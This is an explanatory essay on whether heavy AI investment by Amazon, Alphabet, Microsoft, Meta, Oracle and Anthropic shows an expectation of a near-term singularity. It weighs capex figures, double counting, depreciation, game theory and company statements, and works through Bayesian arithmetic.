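# Does spending on AI show that companies and governments expect a near-term singularity?

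## How spending could be evidence of what people expect

The argument from investment is that current spending on artificial intelligence shows what the spenders expect to happen. According to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026), Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle are on course to more than triple their yearly spending on data centres, chips and other lasting assets between 2024 and 2026, to about $755 billion. Investors have also backed young AI laboratories with little revenue, and governments have made AI a military and industrial priority. Some observers take all this as proof that the people closest to the technology expect a singularity within a few years, meaning a point at which AI improves itself so fast that technical and economic change becomes explosive and hard to predict. Others see it as ordinary rivalry for profit and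 power on an unusual scale.

The argument contains two inferences, which people often treat as one even though either can fail while the other holds. The first is that nobody would spend this much without expecting something enormous. The second is that these people know the technology, so what they expect is probably right.

In *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina* (2025), the venture capitalist David Cahn treated spending as evidence of what companies believe. He wrote of Oracle, Meta and the cloud company CoreWeave that "the only objective that can explain this strategy is AGI", or artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. He made an exception for Microsoft and Amazon, which seemed to him more interested in selling the AI they already had. But he did not conclude that AGI was near. He compared the probability of AGI implied by data-centre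 spending with the probability implied by what scientists know, and thought in October 2025 that the gap between them was growing.

Benedict Evans, a technology analyst, argues that spending on AI doesn't even show that companies believe in AGI. "You don't have to believe in AGI" to think that generative AI matters a great deal, he says in Dan Milmo's *‘We could hit a wall’* (2026), a Guardian article. He says the big companies are spending because AI will change advertising, search, software and social networks, which are businesses they already run.

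### What they might be expecting

Much of the disagreement arises because people use the word "singularity" for very different futures. Economists sometimes use it strictly to mean infinite growth in finite time, as does Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, a newsletter on the economics of AI. Wachter and Wachter use it for a scenario in which AI adds 58% to US output by 2030, or just under 7% a year. That is slower than China's growth in income per head from 1990 to 2020, based on the figures in their historical table. Such growth would be astonishing in a rich country, but it would not be hard to describe or predict in the way the word "singularity" suggests.

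Transformative AI is a looser term for AI that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did, whether or not a singularity follows. Superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans at nearly all mental work, though politicians also use the word for advanced AI in general. Most singularity stories rely on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the research faster.

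A person can expect one of these without the others. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) expects AGI, which he defines as AI that can completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs, within a decade or two. He thinks it will be a far bigger event than most people imagine. Yet he doubts that the first laboratory to build a model that learns on the job will pull far ahead, because he expects its rivals to copy the advance and improve on it, as they have copied earlier ones. Windfall Trust reports that the economist Philip Trammell argues recursive self-improvement may fail to set off a growth explosion, because a data centre full of geniuses cannot split every problem into parts that can be solved at the same time.

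Very fast growth might also arrive before AGI. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) describes simulations with GATE, a model of AI and the economy built at the research group Epoch AI. In the model's standard version, growth can pass 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of economically useful tasks. Reaching 30% a year, the paper's threshold for "explosive" growth, requires automating roughly 50 to 70% of tasks. Potlogea and Ho do not trust the model's dates (it gives growth of 23% in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely), but with all the extra frictions they add, growth still reaches 12% a year at 40% automation.

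A chief executive can predict that AI will transform the economy, or that AGI is coming, without predicting that a singularity will follow.

### What kind of money?

Headlines put several kinds of money side by side as though they were the same thing.

| Kind of money | What it is | Cash paid so far |
|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure (capex) | Money a company spends on lasting assets such as data centres and chips | Nearly all, for past years; none, for a forecast |
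| Purchase commitment | A contract to pay for goods or computing capacity in future years | Usually little |
| Funding round | A sale of new shares by a private company | Up to the sum announced; some investors pay in stages |
| Valuation | The latest share price multiplied by the number of shares | Only the price of the shares sold |
| Budget request | What a government department asks for | None |
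| Appropriation | What the legislature actually grants | None at first; the department may then spend it |

Valuations are the easiest figures to mistake for spending. If an investor pays $10 billion for 1% of a laboratory, the laboratory is valued at $1 trillion, but the investor has spent only $10 billion.

Even capex, the most reliable figure in the table, is an imperfect measure of AI spending. The five big companies spent about $150 billion a year in 2022 and 2023, before the boom, and some of that went on warehouses and offices. They also define capex differently. For example, Microsoft, unlike Amazon, includes certain leases.

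Double counting is the larger problem. Suppose a laboratory signs a contract to rent a dollar's worth of computing in 2028. The laboratory reports the dollar as a purchase commitment, and the cloud company adds the same dollar to its order backlog, which is its total of unfulfilled contracts. The cloud company then has to build the capacity, so it spends roughly a dollar on capex, or somewhat less if it is to make a profit. A large part of that capex goes to a chipmaker, which reports it as revenue. Anyone who adds up the four announcements gets about four dollars of AI spending, although the customer has promised to buy only one dollar of computing.

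The chain exists in practice. Wachter and Wachter base their estimate of Amazon's 2027 capex partly on contracts under which OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its competitor Anthropic will take seven gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's own chips. The chain is sometimes circular. Milmo describes an arrangement in which OpenAI buys chips from Nvidia while Nvidia invests in OpenAI. IEEE ComSoc's *Will Nvidia’s Retreat from Circular Financing Deals Curtail the AI CAPEX Infrastructure Spending Frenzy?* warns that laboratories and data-centre builders would struggle to finance their plans if Nvidia stopped investing, and that the cloud companies might then cut their capex.

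Smaller companies such as CoreWeave own data centres and rent them to the giants, which record the rent as a running cost, outside capex. Wachter and Wachter therefore add the $38 billion that these smaller companies and Elon Musk's xAI spent on building in 2025 to the giants' capex. Adding the rent as well would count the same data centres twice.

The strength of the argument from investment depends on how many independent judgements lie behind the total. Four entries in that total need not reflect four independent judgements about AI. The chipmaker only has to believe that the cloud company will pay its bill, and the cloud company only has to believe that the laboratory will pay. Only the laboratory and its funders need a view about what AI will be able to do in 2028.

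### Other reasons to spend the same money

Axios' *What AI's spending boom is really buying* (2025) reports that the companies give several reasons at once for their spending: to reach AGI or superintelligence, to get the computing they need to serve customers, and to compete with China.

Ordinary profit-seeking could explain much of the spending. Evans points out that oil and gas extraction costs about $600 billion a year, so AI capex is "not an impossible amount of money". However, the five companies' forecast for 2026 is already higher than that. The investor site Livewire Markets' *Can AI justify the current capex boom?* argues that Microsoft, Google and Amazon are building because customers have already signed for the capacity, whereas OpenAI is building in the hope that customers will come. This distinction is useful, but it weakens to the extent that the backlog consists of promises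 from AI laboratories, because the cloud companies' demand then also depends on the laboratories finding customers.

Fear of a rival can push companies to spend more than profit alone would justify. Cahn made this case in an earlier essay for Sequoia Capital, *The Game Theory of AI CapEx*, which concluded that overbuilding "may be perfectly rational". He wrote, "Every time Microsoft escalates, Amazon is motivated to escalate to keep up." Wachter and Wachter cite older theory that in a winner-takes-all research race, each firm invests as if it might win, and together they invest too much. Companies may also spend to protect what they have. One that earns $100 billion a year from a business that AI might destroy would rationally pay a great deal to keep it, and to outsiders that spending would look like a bet on growth.

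According to the competition explanation, rivals would spend this way for ordinary profit or military advantage even if they didn't expect a singularity.

Spending can also be a long shot. An investor who sees a 2% chance of getting back a hundred times his stake would double his money on average, though he will probably lose it. If he makes such a bet on a singularity, his investment is evidence that he does not rule one out, but not that he predicts one.

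AI spending may also be a bubble. Wachter and Wachter recall the fibre-optic networks of the late 1990s, when companies laid cable that later demand did not justify. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Alphabet, has spoken of "elements of irrationality" in the AI boom, according to Milmo. People in a bubble can be sincere but mistaken, so their spending can show what they expect without showing that they are right. Their beliefs can also be mixed with salesmanship. Merchant (2024), in *AI Generated Business*, recounts that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2019 that the company had no idea how it would earn revenue, and that once it had built a generally intelligent system it would ask the system to find a return for investors. Merchant thinks Altman was serious, and also argues that the promise of AGI has served the company as a tool for raising money, recruiting and marketing.

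### How far the evidence should move anyone

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows what follows from having so many explanations. Suppose an observer starts with a 10% probability that a company's leaders expect a near-term singularity. If they do expect one, heavy spending is 90% likely. If they don't, it is still 60% likely, because profit and rivalry would produce much of it anyway. On seeing the spending, the observer should move to

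(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.60) = 0.09 / 0.63 ≈ 14%.

The numbers are only illustrative, but in general, evidence that both explanations predict changes belief very little. The San Francisco Fed's *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* provides an example. It found that all the growth in capital investment by US public firms since early 2024 came from firms that were positive about AI, while investment by the others shrank slightly. This ties spending to optimism, but a firm can be optimistic about AI when it merely expects better advertising software.

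The result depends almost entirely on the 60% figure. Someone who agrees with Cahn that only AGI can explain the spending, and who thinks AGI would lead to a singularity, might use 5% instead, which raises the result to 67%. Someone who agrees with Evans might use 90%, in which case the estimate stays at 10%. Double counting also distorts the result. An observer who treats the four appearances of one dollar as four separate pieces of evidence, each as strong as in the example, would move from 10% to 36% because of a single contract.

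Better evidence has to come from cases where the explanations predict different things. The five tests for finding such cases cover the size of the spending, its timing, contract terms, conduct and formal statements.

### The five tests

Size asks whether ordinary returns could justify the sum. Wachter and Wachter turn the question into a calculation. They assume that companies keep building until the last data centre just earns the return that shareholders require. In their model the amount of capital a company wants rises in step with productivity, so a surge in investment implies a surge in the productivity that managers believe in. They put AI capital before the boom at $620 billion and investment over 2024–2027 at $2,452 billion, of which $1,090 billion is their own estimate for 2027. They also assume that AI equipment loses a quarter of its value each year. The jump in productivity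 is then

(2,452 / 620 + 1 − 0.25) / (1 + 3 × 0.25) ≈ 2.7,

where the bottom line allows for three years of replacing worn-out equipment. Managers who are spending rationally must think AI has become about 2.7 times as productive.

That is a big claim, but the jump it describes would add only about 5% to US output by 2030. The paper reaches its singularity scenario by adding two more jumps of the same size, each with a 50% chance. Wachter and Wachter chose 50% to represent maximum uncertainty, with industry forecasts in mind, and did not derive it from the spending figures. So in the best formal version of the argument from investment, capital spending is evidence of a belief in a large commercial success, but the step from there to a singularity is an assumption.

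The size of the spending can also count against the argument. In the GATE model, the best level of AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, because full automation would capture much of the roughly $50 trillion that the world pays its workers each year. Actual spending was a tiny fraction of that. Perhaps the spenders do not believe in full automation, or they doubt they could keep the gains, or the model is wrong; Potlogea and Ho say they cannot pin down the main reason. Still, the same spending can be called more than people who doubt AGI would spend and far less than people who expect it would, which is awkward for the argument.

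One test is whether payment dates and asset lives fit an early singularity. If a company buys a chip in 2026 and it lasts four years, the figure used in Wachter and Wachter's calculation, the chip has to earn back its cost by about 2030. The buyer must therefore expect strong demand soon, but this is equally consistent with an early singularity and with strong sales of office software. A rental contract running into the 2040s suggests that the planner expects the world to be recognisable then, though land and electricity might hold their value whether or not a singularity happens.

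The terms of a contract show what each side assumes, and debt is the clearest case. Milmo reports a Morgan Stanley estimate that $2.9 trillion will go into data centres by 2028. The big cloud companies' cash flow would cover only half of that, and lenders would supply much of the rest. A lender gets back the same loan and interest however well the technology does, so it needs to believe only that the borrower will stay solvent. A shareholder would share in the gains from a spectacular outcome, and so has a reason to pay for that possibility. Cancellation rights also matter, because a contract that the buyer can cancel after two years doesn't show what the buyer expects in year five.

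One way to test whether spenders expect a singularity is to look for things they do that somebody expecting one would not. Patel applies this test to the AI laboratories, which pay a whole supply chain of companies to build practice environments where models learn to use a web browser or fill in a spreadsheet. He argues that most of this work is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do. One reply is that teaching a common skill once is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it separately. Patel grants this for browsers and similar tools, but thinks that most jobs depend on knowledge particular to one company. Another reply is that the training is a step towards an automated AI researcher, which will solve the rest. Patel answers that such a researcher doesn't need to know how to make consultants' slides. That seems right, but a laboratory that expected AGI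 in three years would still need revenue until then, and could earn some by selling models that make slides. Paying for this training is therefore evidence against complete confidence that AGI will arrive very soon, but much weaker evidence against a hedged belief that it will.

Formal statements are those a company makes to investors or regulators under legal liability. US law lets investors sue over material misstatements in a prospectus, so companies have reason to choose their words there more carefully than a chief executive does in an interview. But a filing can still include very large figures that commit the company to nothing. Wachter and Wachter discuss a May 2026 filing by SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, that cites an AI-related market of $26.5 trillion. That total is a ceiling on possible sales, not a forecast, and $22.7 trillion of it is another organisation's estimate of the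 entire digital economy in 2026. The filing also sets a goal of launching 100 gigawatts of AI computing into orbit each year, with first deployments "as early as 2028". A company loses little if it misses a date stated that way. The number of years over which a company writes off its chips is more informative, because its reported profit depends on it.

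## The cloud companies' data-centre spending

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $210 billion on capex between July and September 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). That was 84% more than in the same months of 2025. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft rent much of their computing power to customers through their cloud divisions, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Azure. Meta builds mostly for its own apps and AI models.

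The table gives each company's third-quarter results and its guidance, which is what the company tells investors to expect. Free cash flow is the cash a business brings in minus its capex.

| Company | Capex, July–September 2026 | Guidance for 2026 | Free cash flow | Outlook for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | About $220 billion | −$42.4 billion over twelve months | "Meaningfully more" |
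| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion in the quarter | "Increase significantly" |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | About $170 billion | +$18.6 billion in the quarter | Growth in the fiscal year to June 2027 |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion in the quarter | "Continue investing aggressively" |
| Together | $210.2 billion | $720–740 billion | | No company gave a figure |

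Amazon (2026) reports free cash flow over twelve months, so its shortfall looks worse than it should beside the others. Meta's shortfall is small. Meta (2026) reports that operations brought in $32.8 billion in the quarter, about $2 billion less than its capex. Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies together had $62 billion left after capex over the past year, down from $209 billion a year earlier. He thinks they will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027.

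Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative in the spring for the first time in its 22 years as a public company, according to CNA's *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss, Ad Slowdown* (2026) reports that the company still holds $265 billion in cash and securities, and that more than half of the latest shortfall came from a $5.2 billion payment for an old European fine. Alphabet also raised $28.7 billion from bonds and $12.4 billion from new shares during the quarter. Its managers are choosing to spend faster than the business earns, and they could keep doing so for years.

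### Why published totals differ

Even careful totals for the same quarter differ by a billion dollars or more. *Follow the CAPEX* includes Amazon's finance leases, which accounting rules treat much like purchases paid for in instalments. *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years* (2026) gives a lower Amazon figure of $77.3 billion, which lowers the total for the four companies to about $209 billion.

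An accounting change at Microsoft had a larger effect. In July Microsoft (2026) told analysts that it would extend the estimated life of its data centres and offices from 15 to 25 years. Microsoft counts a lease as capex if it covers most of a building's life (a finance lease), but not if it covers a smaller part (an operating lease). A 15-year lease therefore counts if the building's estimated life is 15 years, but probably doesn't if it is 25. Microsoft's capex forecast for 2026 fell from $190 billion to $175 billion, although its spending plans had not changed, as CNA's *Microsoft says cash will keep flowing from AI, shares rise* explains.

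Microsoft's head of investor relations blamed the October cut to $170 billion on late deliveries of capacity by outside suppliers, according to CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears*. The $20 billion drop from the spring forecast therefore did not mean that Microsoft was retreating from its spending plans.

Some data-centre spending is not included in any cloud company's capex total. Meta owns 20% of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that will cost $41 billion in total, and it will rent the buildings from 2028 and 2029. Meta's capex does not include the other 80%, about $33 billion, which its partners own.

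Oracle and SpaceX are also building data centres. CNA reports that Oracle expects its capex to peak this fiscal year and next, and that it has promised to raise no more than $20 billion in additional financing for AI through fiscal 2030. Its fiscal year ends in May, so spending should start to fall around the middle of 2028. Cahn named Oracle as one of the companies whose strategy only AGI could explain. Yet if Oracle's managers expected AI to become explosively valuable around 2028, it would be strange to cut spending then. Oracle may have little choice, because it has far less cash than Alphabet and its lenders have limits, so its plan may reflect those limits as much as its managers' expectations.

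Microsoft added about one gigawatt of capacity between April and June 2026. SpaceX, which rents computing to Anthropic, hopes to launch 100 gigawatts a year into orbit, which would be 25 times that pace.

### What a year's spending has to earn

Suppose the four companies spend $740 billion, the top of their guidance for 2026, on equipment that lasts five years, and their shareholders require a return of 15% a year. The equipment has to earn enough gross profit, meaning revenue minus running costs such as electricity and staff, to cover two things. One is a fifth of the purchase price, because a fifth of the equipment's life has gone. The other is 15% on the money tied up. In the first year that comes to

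740 / 5 + 0.15 × 740 = 148 + 111 = $259 billion.

The amount the equipment has to earn each year falls as the companies recover their money. By the fifth year they have only $148 billion left to recover, so the equipment has to earn that plus a $22 billion return, or $170 billion. The total over the five years is about $1,073 billion, and the companies will also need a return on their 2027 purchases.

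A four-year life would raise the first-year figure to $296 billion, and a required return of 10% would lower it to $222 billion. Accounting for buildings separately would also lower it, because they last longer than chips. Alphabet spent about 65% of its infrastructure money in the third quarter on servers and networking equipment, which it generally writes off over six years. The rest went on data centres, which have lives of seven to 40 years. If all four companies bought that mix and the buildings lasted 25 years, the first-year figure would be about $202 billion.

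Cloud sales are the closest public measure of what the equipment brings in. In the third quarter, AWS had revenue of $46.0 billion, Azure $33.2 billion and Google Cloud $30.7 billion. Their combined revenue was about $110 billion, up from roughly $71 billion a year earlier, an increase of about $157 billion at an annual rate. If running costs take 40% of revenue (an illustrative figure), earning $259 billion in gross profit would require $432 billion in new sales. The three businesses now sell about $440 billion a year, so on this measure the 2026 spending pays off only if the companies roughly double sales that took them two decades to build up.

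That comparison is too harsh, since much of the equipment bought in 2026 isn't running yet. It is fairer to compare this year's growth in profit with the rate of spending a year ago. AWS made an operating profit of $17.8 billion in the quarter, up from $11.4 billion a year earlier. Google Cloud made $11.1 billion, more than three times as much as a year earlier. At an annual rate, their combined profit has risen by at least $55 billion, after depreciation, the yearly charge for equipment wearing out. Amazon and Alphabet were spending at a rate of about $240 billion a year in the third quarter of 2025, so the increase is more than the $36 billion that would be a 15% return on that spending.

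By the two companies' own accounts, ordinary cloud growth has more than paid for last year's rate of building. This comparison may be too favourable, because depreciation starts only when equipment goes into service, so some of the cost is not yet in the accounts, and because not all the extra profit comes from new equipment. Even so, a manager could approve a larger budget based on these figures without any opinion about AGI.

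Sales of AI alone look weaker. In July Amazon said that its AI cloud business and its chip business were each selling at a rate of more than $25 billion a year, according to Mint's *Amazon's cloud business grows 39%, but $42 billion in cash flows out* (2026). The two may overlap, since some customers rent AI services that run on Amazon's chips. On the five-year, 15% assumptions, Amazon's $220 billion of capex for 2026 needs $77 billion of gross profit in its first year. Even without any overlap, the two businesses' sales would total only about $50 billion. But sales at both were at least doubling each year, and some of the capex goes on warehouses. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, also says that customers who buy AI buy more ordinary cloud services with it.

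He expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. From the present rate of $184 billion a year, two years of 40% growth would add about $177 billion in annual sales. The forecast is optimistic for a business of this size, but AWS grew by 39% in the past year.

### From the bill to a belief in AGI

Some people go further and infer from the amount spent that the companies believe in AGI. They take Wachter and Wachter's total of $2.45 trillion for 2024–2027 and subtract the equipment that will have worn out by the end of that period, leaving about $1.7 trillion. To cover 25% annual depreciation and a 15% return, the remaining equipment has to earn about $670 billion a year. If the sellers of AI keep a third of what their customers save on wages, those savings must reach $2 trillion a year. The American jobs that AI could help with pay about $8.5 trillion a year, so the people in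 them would have to become roughly 24% more productive. They conclude that the companies, which can do this calculation themselves, must expect AGI soon.

The arithmetic is sound, but several of the inputs are doubtful. About 44% of the $2.45 trillion is estimated spending for 2027, much of which the companies can still cancel. The calculation also counts only American wages, though these companies sell all over the world. Workers worldwide earn roughly $50 trillion a year, the figure used in the GATE model's estimate. If AI could help with the same share of their work, the necessary gain would fall from 24% to about 7%. Meta and Google would also earn part of their return from advertising, which needn't replace anybody's labour.

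The sellers' one-third share is also a guess, and a lower share would strengthen the argument. If competition from cheaper models left sellers only a tenth, customers would have to save $6.7 trillion, or about 79% of the American wages in question. Saving that much would take something close to AGI. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the sellers' share, which nobody knows.

Even the original result doesn't require AGI. A tool that made office workers 24% more productive without replacing them would be one of the most valuable products ever sold. And each company decides only on its own spending, knowing that its rivals are deciding too, so the last step of the argument is wrong to treat the companies as one investor who decides that the total is worth spending.

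### How long the chips last

Depreciation spreads the cost of an asset over its life. A company that pays $60,000 for a server and writes it off over six years records a cost of $10,000 a year. If it writes the server off over four years, it records $15,000 a year. The company spends the same cash in both cases, but the longer life makes its current profits look higher.

If Alphabet spends $200 billion in 2026 and 65% goes on servers and networking, depreciating that equipment over six years means a charge of about $22 billion a year. Over four years, the annual charge would be about $33 billion. The $11 billion difference, from one year's purchases, is about what Google Cloud earned in the third quarter. Wachter and Wachter's rate of wear is much closer to the four-year figure.

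The dispute is mainly about how long a chip remains worth running, since a chip can still work and be obsolete. New chips do more computing for each dollar and each unit of electricity. Microsoft says its own Maia 200 gives 30% better performance per dollar than the newest other hardware in its fleet. When a data centre has a fixed supply of power, an old chip uses electricity that a better one could use, so replacing it early may make financial sense. The argument for longer lives is that older chips can move to easier work, and customers will still rent them when nothing else is available. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said in July that demand exceeded supply and that short-term rental prices reflected it. But she also called the shortage "relatively extreme". Six-year lives are easy to defend while every chip has a customer, but they won't be properly tested until supply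 catches up with demand.

The server lifetimes that companies use in their accounts don't clearly show whether they expect a singularity. If AI were about to design much better chips, today's chips would lose their value sooner, and a company that believed this should shorten those lifetimes. But if AI were about to make computing enormously valuable, even old chips might earn well for years. Alphabet's six-year lifetime is consistent with servers ageing much as they did before, but it doesn't rule out the other possibilities.

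Microsoft has shifted its capital spending towards short-lived equipment. Roughly half of it went on chips and similar items in the third quarter of 2025 (Directions on Microsoft, 2025), and about two-thirds by the spring of 2026. ServerNews' *Microsoft опубликовала квартальный отчёт*, a Russian trade report, puts the share at 75% in the third quarter of 2026 and interprets it as a preference for equipment that pays for itself quickly.

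Accounting could explain most of the last rise in the short-lived share, from about two-thirds to 75%. In the spring quarter Microsoft's capex was $41 billion, of which about $27 billion was for short-lived assets and $5.6 billion was finance leases, mainly for data-centre sites. Without the leases, the short-lived share would have been about 77%. From July, when the new accounting lives for buildings took effect, more of Microsoft's new leases fell outside capex, so the share could have risen to 75% with no change in what the company was acquiring. The earlier rise, from half to two-thirds, came before the accounting change and looks real, though higher component prices may have contributed.

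Microsoft's preference for short-lived equipment is still some evidence about its plans. CRN's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* reports that Hood said in October 2025 that the company was matching the lives of its chips to the length of customers' contracts, which reduces the risk of buying too many. In July an analyst asked how Microsoft would protect itself if the industry had overbuilt. She answered that if demand changes, "you just slow down" purchases of chips, the largest part of the cost. Managers who were sure of explosive demand within a few years would have little use for that option, but Hood values it, as any careful finance chief would.

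Long-term commitments limit how far the companies can cut their spending. Microsoft has signed data-centre leases worth $329 billion that have not yet begun, CNA reports. Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, and another $152 billion of leases and other obligations. The purchase commitments cover computing capacity, inventory and energy over several years, and are more than four times Alphabet's capital spending for 2026. Alphabet's commitments are the strongest sign among the four companies of confidence in lasting demand, but a company would also sign early if it feared a long shortage of chips and power.

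By June, Microsoft's cloud and software customers had signed contracts for $678 billion of future sales, 84% more than a year before. Much of this growth came from OpenAI, and without it the increase was only 25%. The contracts had an average duration of 2.3 years, weighted by size. Current sales depend much less on AI laboratories, since nearly 90% of Microsoft's cloud revenue in the year to June came from customers that don't build frontier models.

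### Why rivals might build even if nobody expects a singularity

Game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, gives one reason why companies might all spend more than they would like. In a simple example, two cloud companies must each decide whether to build new data centres or hold back. The numbers are yearly profits in billions of dollars, with the company's own profit first and its rival's second.

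| | Rival holds | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Company holds** | 5, 5 | 1, 7 |
| **Company builds** | 7, 1 | 3, 3 |

If neither company builds, they share the customers and each makes 5. If only one builds, it takes customers from the other and makes 7, leaving its rival with 1. If both build, they still share the customers, but each makes 3 because it has paid for new data centres.

Building is the company's better choice whatever its rival does. If the rival holds, building earns 7 and holding earns 5. If the rival builds, building earns 3 and holding earns 1. The rival reasons the same way, so both build and make 3 each, although they would have made 5 each if both had held. The game doesn't assume AGI, since the profits could come entirely from renting computers to banks and supermarkets.

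Overbuilding can be rational in this way, as Cahn argued. The spending makes both companies poorer, but each is still right to spend, even if both know the industry is building too much.

This result depends on the payoffs. If building were so expensive that two builders made only 0.5 each, a company whose rival was certain to build would do better to hold back, which earns it 1. One company would then build and the other would stay out. Rivalry explains a race only while falling behind is worse for a company than overbuilding, and for a company under financial pressure, overbuilding may become worse. Oracle's planned peak in spending could be an example.

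Companies also compete quarter after quarter, so in principle each could limit its spending as long as its rivals did, but this is hard to arrange in practice. Competition law forbids rivals from agreeing to limit capacity, and data centres take so long to build that a company could fall well behind before it could respond to a rival's expansion.

An all-pay contest is a harsher version of the same problem, in which everyone pays what they bid, whether or not they win. Suppose two equal companies compete for a market worth 100, and the one that spends more gets all of it. No fixed budget works. If one company always spent 60, the other would spend 61 and win, so the first would have done better to spend nothing. The only stable outcome is for each to be unpredictable and pick any amount between 0 and 100 with equal probability. A company that spends x then wins with probability x/100, and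 its expected profit is

(x / 100) × 100 − x = 0.

On average, each company spends 50. Together they spend 100, the full value of the market, so neither can expect to gain anything. Real boards don't set their budgets at random, but the model shows how competition can lead companies to spend as much as a market is worth, even when they all judge its value correctly.

The losing company usually keeps part of the market. If the winner gets 80 and the loser 20, both companies can count on 20, so they compete only for the difference of 60. On average, they spend 60 between them and each ends with 20. If the split is 60 to 40, they spend only 20. The market is worth 100 in every case, but total spending ranges from 20 to 100 depending on how unequal the companies expect the shares to be.

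This makes it hard to infer beliefs from budgets. Total spending of 60 could come from a market of 100 that splits 80 to 20, or from a market of 600 that splits 55 to 45 (330 to 270), because the gap between the two shares is 60 in both cases.

Some evidence suggests that this is not a winner-take-all contest. All three big clouds are growing quickly, so none is yet taking the market from the others. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told analysts in July that "every model is substitutable" in the system Microsoft is building, and that customers should be able to swap one model for another. If he is right, a few months' lead in models is worth little, and winning is worth far less than it would be if one laboratory's AI could improve itself until rivals could not catch up.

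When demand for computing exceeds supply, the case that companies are in a ruinous race is weaker, because each can fill new data centres without taking customers from its rivals. Companies may be doing much of the present spending simply because customers are waiting and the equipment is profitable, rather than because of rivalry or an expected singularity. Rivalry would matter more if the companies kept building after the shortage ended.

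### What the companies tell investors

Investors worry about underinvesting as well as overspending. Alphabet's results sent its shares down sharply, and CNA described concern both that the company was spending too much and that it might fall behind rivals by spending too little. Meta also cited competition as a reason for creating a new class of shares that it can sell to raise money. Its board pointed to the scale of investment "required to compete" during the AI transition, and the need to remain a leader against competitors at home and abroad. The new shares carry no votes, so they also let Meta raise money without weakening chief executive Mark Zuckerberg's control.

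Jassy defends Amazon's spending by pointing to a rare opportunity. He told analysts in October that it might be more convenient to spread the cost over 25 years, but "that's not the world that we live in". He thinks AWS's annual revenue could reach a trillion dollars in five to ten years. It is $184 billion today, so it would have to grow by about 40% a year to get there in five years, or 18% a year to get there in ten. Either rate would be remarkable for so large a company, but the forecast assumes that AWS will still be a cloud business in 2036 and that sales will still be the measure of its success. Jassy expects the revenue to come from companies moving their ordinary computing to AWS as well as from AI.

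Nadella has acknowledged that a bust is possible. When the analyst asked in July about overbuilding, he said that "all of us" were reading a book about 1873, when a boom in American railway investment ended in a financial panic. He expected "ups and downs" but thought the long-term shift was clear. To manage the risk, he was relying on a broad mix of customers and products and on efficient operation. His remarks suggest that he expects AI to matter for decades and some of the people building it to lose money.

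Zuckerberg is the exception, saying in Meta's October results that the company had made progress "toward delivering personal superintelligence for everyone". Fitzgerald, who tracks the word "superintelligence", found no mention of it in Amazon's or Alphabet's results. Those two companies, which explain their spending in terms of customers, account for well over half of the four companies' planned capital spending for 2026. Their not mentioning superintelligence is weak evidence of what their executives privately believe, because an executive who expected a singularity might still prefer to talk to shareholders about cloud contracts.

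Meta spends the least of the four in dollars but the most relative to revenue. Its third-quarter capex was 54% of its revenue, compared with 49% at Microsoft, 40% at Alphabet and 39% at Amazon. It also lacks a large cloud business whose customers could pay for the data centres. If any of the four companies' spending reflects a belief in superintelligence, Meta's is the most likely to.

Even Meta's spending is mixed evidence, because AI already benefits its ordinary advertising business. The company says its AI investments are substantially increasing advertising revenue through better recommendations and more efficient selling, and its average price per advertisement rose by 14% in a year. Meta admits that its newer AI work will take longer to pay off. Its new AI model, Muse, is expensive to run, but Meta expects to make it more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. It told investors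 that Muse should then become profitable once sales grow, and highly profitable if computing costs keep falling for a few more years.

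## Anthropic's prospectus and computing contracts

The cloud companies' backlogs depend partly on whether AI laboratories can pay. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the first leading laboratory to make its accounts public. It published a prospectus (Form S-1) on 26 October 2026, amended it on 2 and 10 November, and began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November. Its leaders have made dramatic predictions about AI for years. Those predictions appear in the prospectus alongside the company's contracts, and they carry legal liability there.

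### Revenue, losses and the share sale

Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, about thirteen times as much as a year earlier. Its net loss was $104 billion, but about $94.3 billion of that was a non-cash charge on convertible notes and similar instruments rather than spending, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

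A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares on agreed terms. Suppose an investor lends $10 billion and can swap the loan for shares worth $10 billion. If the share price triples, the note is worth about $30 billion, and the company records a $20 billion loss without paying out any cash. Most of Anthropic's loss arose this way, because investors came to value the company more highly.

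The operating result, which excludes the notes, is much closer to zero. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. The third-quarter loss includes a $2 billion non-cash charge for a donation-matching programme, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. Without that charge, the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

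In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the October filing, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it. The company has promised to spend far more than it has spent so far.

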